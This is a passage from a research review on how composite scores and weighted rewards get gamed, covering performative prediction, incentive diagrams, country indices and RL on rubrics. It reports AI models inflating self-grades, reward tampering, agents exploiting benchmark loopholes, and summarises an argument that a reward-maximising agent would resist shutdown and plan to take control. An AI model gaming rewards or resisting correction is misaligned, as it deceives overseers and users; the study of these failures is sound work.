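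A coin example in the paper shows that stable and optimal models can differ. A model predicts that a biased coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ. The true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, so ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model gives heads a probability of 75%, which is correct. The optimal model gives it 83%, while the true probability is only 77%. The optimal model still has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

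The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides such a change in error into learning, which means predicting the existing data better, and steering, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one increases the error on the existing coin by 0.007, and steering then reduces the error by 0.011. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the distinction to firms, which can steer people toward more predictable behaviour if they have enough influence.

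Performative prediction requires no intent. The bank does not aim to cause defaults, and ordinary retraining fits the model to the latest data without searching for ways to change them. In the coin example, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm converges to stability if its average regret, meaning its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight, tends to zero.

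Frankel and Kartik's refitted score is a special case, with a stable coefficient of 0.68 and an optimal one of 0.59. The optimal coefficient is lower because the agents' response makes the data less informative. The coin's response, by contrast, makes prediction easier.

These effects are hard to detect from the data. At a stable point, new data never contradict the model, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. High accuracy therefore does not show whether a system has modeled its users accurately or changed them.

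A trial on a small group can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on a model's error when both the people in the training sample and the wider population react to its predictions. In the worst case, these reactions make the predictions more accurate in the sample but less accurate in the population. The case study uses German records of job seekers. A prediction of long unemployment can get a person into a training programme, which may then shorten the unemployment. The guarantee about the model's error in the population weakens as more people enter training because of the predictions. A pilot study of a composite score may therefore confirm an indicator partly because the participants were responding to it.

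### Selection for changing the inputs

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, cautions against treating the field as a repackaging of Goodhart's law. Some of the effects that predictions have on outcomes are welcome. A working collision alert makes its own prediction false, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs auto-induced distributional shift, and they study when a learning algorithm will exploit it against the designer's wishes. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

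In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating reduces its reward by 0.5 now and adds 1 in the next round. The designers want the agent to consider only its present reward, so it should defect, and a simple learner does. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round had higher rewards when the program compared them, so it copied them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection, because it credited the present action with the effects of a similar earlier action.

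They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increases interest in its topic, and users who are not interested in the articles they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Compared with ordinary training at equal accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that. This resembles Wang and Huang's threshold, but the evidence comes from one toy environment. The comparison also uses accuracy as the measure of capability, and changing the users can itself raise accuracy.

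These learners can change people without aiming to, because selection on results is enough to produce that behavior. A company also selects on results when it tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best user ratings, and it may end up with the version that changed its users most.

### Causal paths from output to score

Causal diagrams can show in advance where such incentives are possible. A diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for the payoff it optimises, and arrows for causal influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, when the agent acts optimally, its payoff depends on how its decision affects X, apart from the decision's other effects. The paper proves that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through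 X to the payoff. For a recommender that earns reward for clicks, one path leads from the posts it shows through the user's changed opinions to the clicks. The recommender might therefore gain from posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the decision to them, so the diagram does not allow a control incentive on them.

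The same criterion applies to a composite score, where each reading is the true level t plus an error e. Any useful score has a path through t. There is also a path through e if the system's output affects how accurately the judge reads it, and a path through the weights if a procedure updates them from the system's own behaviour. Fixing the weights beforehand, out of the system's reach, removes the incentive to influence them. When the weights adapt, standard training does not exploit that path directly, because each round rewards answers under the current weights and ignores how those answers affect the next ones. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden. A developer could reveal it by running the training several times and keeping the model with the highest final score.

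A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagram for the worked threshold example is the same at every budget, even though influence is worthwhile only above a certain budget. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams don't show which incentives are stronger.

The earlier paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues applies these diagrams to its diamond game. In one version, the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects this if the agent visits them. The highest-scoring policy sets the reward function's parameters so that both objects give reward, then collects both. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own camera view, and it gets the most reward by filling the view with fakes and going to the goal area. In a composite, adding fake diamonds corresponds to changing e.

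The causal account comes closer to intent than the other two because it separates means from side effects. If a recommender changes its users in a way that does not affect its reward, it has no incentive to cause that change. Even so, the account describes what optimal behaviour would exploit. Everitt and colleagues, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and the account does not require the agent to understand what it is doing.

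*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning, where a path leads from each action to every later state and reward. An agent may therefore gain from influencing a measurement well before it takes place.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a condition under which manipulation is certain to be optimal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most r, which is below 1, and the agent can always take an action that sets the observed reward to 1. Each step of honest work then earns at least 1 − r less than that action, so manipulation is optimal however much the agent values the future. A model that grades itself and receives the grade as its reward meets this condition, and Africa and Ting trained two small language models this way. On a summarisation task, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B,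 rose to about 0.95. Its score for word overlap with reference summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 when that score was the reward.

The reward did not cause all of the inflation. When the self-grade had no effect on the reward, it still exceeded the overlap score by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when it was the reward. A model can also inflate its grades and still do good work, as the other model, Mistral-7B, did in arithmetic, where it got 75% of the answers right. In a composite where a self-grade is one indicator among several, the best strategy would be to inflate that grade and work on the indicators that the system cannot inflate.

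*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a capable agent that maximises its total future reward would overwrite the stored reward values if it could, and would then have reason to stop people from undoing the change. It would wait until it had a workable plan for taking control, to avoid being shut down. The argument requires an agent that plans far ahead and aims for the highest possible reward. Training on a score does not guarantee such an agent, because an incentive can exist without the learner pursuing it.

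## Evidence from published indices of countries and AI models

Anyone who has an index's indicator values can recompute its ranking with different weights. Such re-analysis shows how much a party could gain from favourable weights or from changing a single indicator. A ranking that changes easily is open to gaming, but showing that someone has gamed it requires records of what the scored parties, or the people handling the data, did. Among the indices below, such records exist for the World Bank's Doing Business report and for a simulated shop that tests AI agents.

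### Stated weights and actual influence

An indicator's influence on a ranking depends on its weight, its variance and its correlation with the other indicators. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If the three are unrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final score. Rescaling all three to the same variance corrects this, but if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each of them shares 66% of its variance with the final score, while publications share only 23%.

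Paruolo and his co-authors measure an indicator's influence on a composite score with a statistic called the correlation ratio. An analyst fits a curve that predicts the composite from the indicator, then divides the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the composite. The result is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if the indicator stayed fixed. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20 and a correlation ratio of about 0.2. Recruiters' opinions had a weight of 0.10 but a correlation ratio of 0.54.

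*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to the Resource Governance Index, which rated 58 countries on how openly and accountably they managed oil, gas and mining. The index's builders considered reporting practices twice as important as each of the other three components. In the table, influence is each component's correlation ratio divided by the sum of all four.

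| Component | Stated weight | Influence | Weight needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.12 |
| Reporting practices | 0.4 | 0.303 | 1.30 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.2 | 0.276 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.2 | 0.211 | 0.05 |

Reporting has only slightly more influence than safeguards because all four components correlate with one another, with coefficients between 0.41 and 0.82. Becker and colleagues used a search program to find weights that would make each component's influence match its stated weight, and the last column shows the result. The match required a negative weight for safeguards. Under those weights, a country could raise its score by dismantling its quality controls, so the correction would have created a new way to game the index.

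When the researchers allowed only positive weights, the program put nearly all the weight on reporting. South Africa fell 31 places and Algeria rose 18. Becker and colleagues suggest that the index could omit the other three components, because reporting is correlated with them and so already captures their information. This works only as long as the correlations last. If only reporting counted, a government could publish better reports without improving its safeguards, and the correlation would weaken in the way Goodhart described. The researchers recommend the optimised weights as a diagnostic tool and advise against applying them blindly.

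When an index is a weighted sum, the gain from moving one indicator alone depends on its stated weight, even if that indicator hardly affects the current ranking. The correlation ratio does not measure this gain. For example, the Good Country Index averages each country's ranks on seven equally weighted components. One of them, peace and security, correlates negatively with the others, and its influence as measured by the correlation ratio is only 0.017. But a country that climbs seven places on peace and security improves its average rank by exactly one, as it would with any other component.

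Matching each indicator's influence on a composite score to its stated importance is easier when the indicators are weakly correlated. For an index of how well European river basins retain water, Becker and colleagues gave five such indicators equal influence by using positive weights between 0.10 and 0.29.

*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) provides a formula that exactly matches each indicator's contribution to its desired weight. It multiplies the desired weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, which cancels the implicit weights that correlations create. In their simulation, they wanted two of five indicators to contribute four times as much variance as each of the others. An ordinary weighted sum achieved this when the correlations were nearly equal but not when they differed widely, while the formula achieved it every time.

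But the formula can also produce negative weights. For two indicators with a correlation of 0.8 and desired weights of 2 and 1, it gives weights in the ratio 1.2 to −0.6. The composite still correlates positively with the second indicator across units, but a unit that improves on that indicator alone loses points.

Normalisation can also add hidden weights. Under min-max scaling, the minimum and maximum thresholds determine how much one unit of the raw indicator adds to the normalised score. In the OECD handbook's technology example, where schooling ranges from 7.1 to 12 years, an extra year adds 0.20. With a range of 0 to 15 years, it would add only 0.07. *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues) shows that changing these thresholds alone can noticeably alter the rankings in the Environmental Performance Index and the European Union's Digital Economy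 and Society Index. It lists 15 other indices that use such thresholds. A government that lobbied for a narrower range on its best indicator could increase that indicator's effective weight without any change to the published weights.

### Rankings under different weights

The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, calculates its Index of Economic Freedom as a plain average of ten components. In the 2014 edition, two components, low taxes ("fiscal freedom") and low government spending, correlated negatively with most of the others. Dialga and Vallée (2015), in *The Index of Economic Freedom*, recomputed the ranking with weights from principal components analysis. The new weights ranged from 0.045 for labour freedom to 0.124 for fiscal freedom.

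| Country | Rank, equal weights | Rank, principal components |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 21 |
| Finland | 19 | 12 |
| South Korea | 31 | 23 |
| Tonga | 104 | 117 |
| Honduras | 112 | 96 |
| Brazil | 114 | 106 |

The top seven countries kept their places, but only 3% of all countries did. Dropping the two problematic components affected some countries more, raising France 43 places and Lesotho 50.

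Dialga and Vallée conclude that the Heritage Foundation should switch to one of the data-based methods they tested, because the foundation has no good theoretical case for equal weights. Their results show that the choice of weights matters a great deal, but not which ranking is right, since weights from principal components don't measure importance. Here, principal components gave the largest weight to fiscal freedom, one of the two components Dialga and Vallée had identified as a problem.

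The new weights would also change how much each reform raises a country's score. Ten more points on any component add one point to the index under equal weights. Under the new weights, they would add 1.24 points for fiscal freedom but only 0.45 for labour freedom. A government that cared only about its score would have a stronger reason to cut taxes, whether or not this made its economy freer overall.

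### Each unit's most flattering weights

Dialga and Vallée's second method is benefit of the doubt. For each country, it uses a linear programme to find the weights that make that country's score, a weighted sum, as large as possible. No weight can be negative, and no country in the group can score above 1 with those weights.

Suppose two peers have indicators of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6), and a third unit has (0.6, 0.3). For the third unit, the programme maximises 0.6·w1 + 0.3·w2 while keeping 0.9·w1 + 0.2·w2 and 0.5·w1 + 0.6·w2 at or below 1. The maximum occurs when both weights are 0.909, which brings both peers to exactly 1. The third unit then scores 0.909 × 0.9, or 0.82.

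If the unit raises only its first indicator to 0.9, weights of 1.11 and 0 give it a perfect score of 1. Raising it to 0.8 would also be enough. At 0.9, the unit could let its second indicator fall from 0.3 to 0 and still score 1. Under equal weights, it would then average 0.45, below the 0.55 of both peers.

A unit that pads an indicator can also lower other units' scores. A fourth unit with indicators of (0.7, 0.3) would score 0.91 in the original group, but only 0.85 after the third unit raises its first indicator to 0.9.

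Real indices produce equally lopsided weights. In Dialga and Vallée's results, all of France's weight is on trade freedom and all of North Korea's is on freedom from corruption. Ravanos and Karagiannis (2020), in *Tricks with the BoD model*, find the same pattern in the United Nations' e-Government Development Index, which averages online services, telecommunications and human capital. About 69% of countries have all their weight on human capital, and almost 12% have it all on online services. Only Monaco has all its weight on telecommunications. It ranks 31st under equal weights, but benefit of the doubt gives it a score of 1, level with Britain, Australia, South Korea and Singapore.

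Ravanos and Karagiannis also prove that the method becomes trivial when one unit is the best on every indicator. In that case, if the indicators are scaled so that the best value is 1, each unit's score is its highest indicator value. A country with values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 would score 0.8, and doubling either of the low values would not raise its score.

One known remedy is to restrict the weights. In the example with two indicators, a rule that neither weight may be more than twice the other would cut the score of a unit at (0.9, 0) from 1 to 0.9. But a unit at (0.9, 0.3) would still score 1, so the rule penalises neglect without stopping the padding that made the neglect possible. Someone must also choose the limit, which brings back the judgement the method was meant to avoid. As the limit gets tighter, the method approaches fixed weights. Another remedy is to use one common set of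 weights for all units. Ravanos and Karagiannis show that if one unit is best on every indicator, this version reduces to a plain average of the normalised indicators, so no unit gets weights chosen in its favour.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Its history includes both kinds of behaviour that need to be distinguished here.

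Governments reformed the particular procedures that the World Bank's Doing Business report measured, which could raise their rank. The report described a standard company in each country's largest business city, or in the two largest cities of the most populous countries. India's government aimed to reach the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, based on data from Delhi and Mumbai. Because effort had moved toward what was scored, firms elsewhere in India could see less improvement even if the scores were accurate and the reforms useful to companies.

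World Bank staff changed data in the Bank's Doing Business index. In December 2020, the Bank reported irregularities affecting China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. With correct data, China would have ranked 85th in 2018 instead of 78th. The Bank commissioned an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021 that Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. According to the report, senior managers put pressure on staff, who first tested changes to the method, such as including data from Hong Kong, and then altered China's data on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes. Kristalina Georgieva, whom the report named as one of those managers, disputed its findings. The Bank discontinued Doing Business the month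 the report came out.

According to this account, China had influence over the organisation that measured it, so it did not need access to the database. This is self-influence through the people who supply the readings. The published weights did not change, so no analysis of weight sensitivity would have detected this influence.

### Composite scores for AI

Builders of AI indices have adopted the same methods. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses the benefit-of-the-doubt method to rate how efficiently organisations spend money on AI models, which charge by the token, a small unit of text. It scores the organisations rather than the models, and covers 39 organisations whose developers share their usage of AI coding tools on a public leaderboard.

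The first indicator is the share of input tokens that a model rereads from a cache, or temporary store, at a discount. The second is how often the model rereads what it has stored there. The third is the share of tokens sent to expensive models, for which a lower value is better.

Under benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, seven of the 39 organisations achieve a perfect score, several of them because nearly all their weight falls on one indicator. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.14 with the ranking under equal weights, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One organisation rises from 34th under equal weights to 2nd because it rereads a lot from its cache, and another falls from 8th to 32nd.

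To make the scores less sensitive to a few extreme peers, Wong and colleagues compare each organisation with 15 randomly drawn peers, repeat this 500 times and average the results. This raises the correlation with equal weights to 0.54 and ranks the two organisations 10th and 8th. Drawing fewer peers protects more against outliers but makes it harder to distinguish between organisations. In this sample, 36 of the 39 organisations score above 90 out of 100. Averaging also makes the scores harder to explain, because the averaged weights are not the best set for any single comparison.

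The indicators partly conflict. Organisations that reread more from their caches tend to score worse on the share of expensive models, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two scores. Wong and colleagues interpret a lack of agreement among indicators as a sign that each captures something different. Becker and colleagues warn that negative correlations may mean a composite combines things that do not belong together. Both readings are possible, but the choice of weights affects the ranking more when units that are strong on one indicator are weak on another.

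Random comparison groups also do nothing about padded readings. An AI coding agent that repeatedly rereads a long, unchanged document raises its organisation's cache indicator, even if the rereading is useless and costs money. Wong and colleagues report no case of this, but the example shows how an AI system's ordinary behaviour can produce the readings used in someone else's score.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) scores AI agents that run a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 days. The composite score gives a weight of 0.7 to business, the growth of the shop's net assets compared with that achieved by scripted programs; 0.2 to reliability, which covers punctual shipping and the handling of returns; and 0.1 to continuity, the share of working periods that the agent attends. The table shows average scores under three sets of weights. The figure of 0.777 for human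 experts is calculated from their component scores.

| Operator | Business only | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 (official) | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
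| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

Changing the weights barely affects the order of the models. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash change places, when reliability gets more weight. The comparison with people is more sensitive, since the human experts lead the best model by 0.008 under the official weights but trail it when only business counts. The choice of which human attempts to count affects this comparison more than the weights do. The human average uses one selected result for each task, and in three cases that result replaced an earlier completed attempt. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead would lower the human average to 0.656, behind two of the models.

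Every operator in the table attended all its working periods, so continuity adds 0.1 to each composite and does not affect the ranking. An earlier version of the program divided the periods attended by the periods played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods received the full continuity score. Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 trials from before they fixed such faults and found 16 in which the agent had quit and kept its full continuity score.

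In 478 of the trials, at least five outstanding orders vanished without a fine when the episode ended and were left out of the reliability score. Agents could also refund customers only 80 cents on the dollar and get full credit for handling the return. Readers can identify unearned credit from these records, but not from a table of rankings under different weights. They cannot tell from the records whether the agents were pursuing that credit. With quitting and vanishing orders, the measurement error grew while the agents used only the shop's ordinary controls. The researchers have since closed the loopholes they found, and a script that tries all of them now averages 0.04.

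*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots and other embodied AI systems respect permissions, recover safely from faults, cope with software upgrades and remain accountable to people. Its composite score has 22 free weights, 18 on individual measures and 4 on the groups that combine them. The researchers use equal weights by default and acknowledge that they did not calibrate the weights against evidence. They ran four simulated systems through 125 scenarios, and the systems ranked in the same order under three sets of group weights.

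That stability is weaker evidence than it appears. All four systems score between 0.997 and 1 on recovery, so moving weight to or from that group has little direct effect on their order. The system with explicit governance controls leads on each of the other three groups and would stay first under almost any weights. The order of the two middle systems depends more on the weights. Under equal weights, the system that picks actions by how feasible they look scores 0.723, and the one that writes code to control the robot scores 0.636. But the code-writing system is better on accountability, and with a weight of 0.7 on that group and 0.1 on each of the others, it would move ahead of the other by 0.595 to 0.591.

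The equal weights also let high scores on some components offset low scores on others to a large degree. The system that chooses actions by feasibility has no concept of authorisation and keeps no audit log, yet it scores 0.723, of which 0.25 comes from recovery. Qin and colleagues recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the composite, which would let readers see this. In a training program that used only the composite, the recovery score would still offset the lack of authorisation and audit logging.

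## Training experiments on weighted sums

Training experiments can show what causes gaming, unlike re-analyses of a published index, because researchers can repeat the training with one change, such as different weights or a different aggregation rule.

### Combined reward models

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. The score was a fixed weighted sum of two indicators. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the reply in the original conversation. The other was a classifier's rating of whether the reply has the same intent as the original, such as asking a question. Human ratings were too expensive, so the reference score was an average of other automatic measures of text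 quality and variety.

When the model trained on only one of the indicators, the reference score rose at first and then fell while the indicator kept rising. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a proxy point. They then estimated how the reference score depends on both indicators together and found that the best combination differed from the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the indicators. A builder who tests each indicator alone may therefore set the wrong limits.

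Their most successful remedy trains the model to bring each indicator to a target, its proxy point, and no further. The program raises an indicator's weight while the indicator is below its target and lowers it, below zero if necessary, once the indicator is above it. This gave higher reference scores than fixed weights, and targets 10% higher or lower did worse. It also limits compensation, because a closer match in wording beyond the target no longer makes up for a shortfall in intent. But the developer needs the reference score to find the targets, and the experiment had only two indicators, while a medical rubric may have thirty.

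### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests the weighted sum on rubrics of that size. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing.

The medical evaluation used HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The proxy score was coverage, the weighted share of points on the benchmark's full checklists, because it rewards the same completeness as the training rubrics. The reference score, appropriateness, used 34 criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, about two of which apply to any one question. These criteria were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that had no part in scoring the training answers, scored the answers on both measures.

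Training on the weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The three training runs ended with appropriateness between 24.3 and 28.4, so the fall was much larger than the variation between runs. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers trained the smaller model again, testing it every 50 rounds, and found that more than half of the fall happened in the first 50 of 300 rounds.

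The smaller model's answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user in the benchmark wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria that applied. One covers wordy referrals to emergency care, which could distract the user from seeking it. The other requires the model to find out what it needs to know to judge the urgency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

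### What the weighted sum pays for

The researchers could see this incentive before they trained anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. On a 100-point scale, naming a checklist item without analysing it added 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, no more than the 1.1 points by which paraphrasing changed it. A model could therefore leave out its most important advice and gain about eight times the lost points with one superficial addition. Recommending a needless test had almost no effect (+0.3). The largest gain, 22.7 points, came from adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required.

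Giving equal weights to criteria of unequal difficulty also favours the easier ones because the training program learns only from differences between answers to the same question. Suppose that two criteria have equal weights, and that the model meets one in half of its answers and the other in 2%. If the model gives eight answers to a question, there is a 99% chance that some will meet the easy criterion and others will not, but only a 15% chance of such a difference on the hard criterion. The program can therefore reinforce the easy criterion far more often.

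This is gaming through compensation, and it needs little self-influence. The policy cannot change the rubric or the weights, and it does not have to mislead the judge, because many of the small credits it collects are for things the answer contains. Judge errors probably add to the effect. Of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in the untrained model's answers, a more lenient judge from the same family as the training judge accepted 27.5%. After training, the share was about 45%.

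*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference for easy indicators in mathematics. A program rather than a model checked whether each answer was correct and within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier than solving competition problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached almost full marks for length within about 100 rounds, and its correctness fell at first.

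Liu and colleagues then tried to correct a larger model's priorities by reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. With the standard training method, this changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A different rule, under which a short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct, worked better. It raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy on the other four mathematics benchmarks stayed the same or fell slightly. The share of overlong answers on AIME rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. The rule brought more consistent gains when Liu and colleagues combined it with their own training method, which puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them.

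The weighted sum failed more visibly in *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. An answer in English scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases.

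Two other models trained the same way also lost accuracy and gained readability, but the judge preferred their translations to those of their original versions in 66% and 53% of cases, so compensation does not always make the overall result worse. The Llama case also includes a measurement error, because a readability formula for Japanese should not give English text a high score. Ichihara and colleagues trace the problem to the larger variance of the readability score and rescale the rewards to correct it.

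### Controls that keep the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical training with one change at a time to test other explanations. The table gives the results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
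| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Conjunctive rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still have had some effect.

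A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the untrained model. Weak penalties (coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01) reduced coverage and left appropriateness below 28. A coefficient of 0.04 brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but it did so by preventing most of the learning. Coverage rose by 1.8 points instead of 5.5.

Reweighting did not help either. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave a negative weight to criteria that asked for needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, slightly below the result with the original weights. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all the weights had been equal at first, tripling the critical ones would still have left about three fifths of the positive points on other criteria. A larger correction might have worked, as it did for Liu and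 colleagues. Other programs adjust the weights during training or drop criteria at random, but they also still use a weighted sum.

As in country indices, nominal weights are a poor guide to influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's effective weight is its nominal weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that do not. Equalising these gaps made rankings less accurate in most of their tests, even when they used the true labels, so they instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference in score between two answers.

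Appropriateness fell under all three evaluation judges, but by different amounts. Under the more lenient judge, coverage rose 17.7 points and appropriateness fell 8.2, compared with 5.5 and 28.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one 14.4. It ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

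The researchers also considered whether the training data were at fault. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no score. The smaller model, trained this way on answers released with the rubrics, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model. Each example was the highest-scoring of six answers under the rubric, so mild selection on the same kind of score did no visible harm. Outside medicine, however, the larger model lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions after this training.

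The effect of the added criterion is harder to reconcile with the study's view that aggregation is the main cause. The criterion covered whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within scope and suited the user, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Adding it to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as changing the aggregation did. The researchers do not count it as part of their remedy because it measures nearly the same things as the reference score. Even so, the result suggests that part of the problem was an omission from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes a similar reversal to rubrics that leave important failures unspecified.

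### Criteria that must hold together

The most direct test of aggregation kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how the judge gave credit for them. The researchers sorted each rubric into two to five groups, and the judge gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This grouping raised appropriateness to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score, and improved coverage.

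Their proposed method, ProRubric, uses the same groups but rewrites each as a short description with a failure clause, which names faults that make an answer fail. A language model does this once, before training. The reward is

R = (W1·d1 + ... + WK·dK) / (W1 + ... + WK)

with, for each group k,

dk = (product of all x in group k) · (1 − fk)

Here Wk is the sum of the absolute weights in the group, x is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and fk is 1 if the failure clause applies. A single unmet criterion makes the product zero. In practice, the judge reads the description and gives one verdict for dk, without calculating the product.

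The rubric for the car accident has four such groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected examinations (36) and clear communication (20). Describing whiplash earned 7 points by itself under the original sum, but it earns nothing under the conjunctive rubric unless the answer also covers life-threatening injuries and explains how the two pains may be connected.

High scores in some groups can still compensate for failure in another. An answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three gets three quarters of the points, as it did under the original sum. The emergency group also requires advice not to eat or drink, so an answer that sends the user to hospital but omits this advice scores zero for the group, just like an answer that never mentions the emergency.

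Conjunctive rubrics reached 36.8 for appropriateness. A simpler method, in which the judge read the whole original checklist and gave the answer one mark from 1 to 10, reached 36.7 with much less variation between runs. However, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers find it harder to trace a holistic score back to individual criteria.

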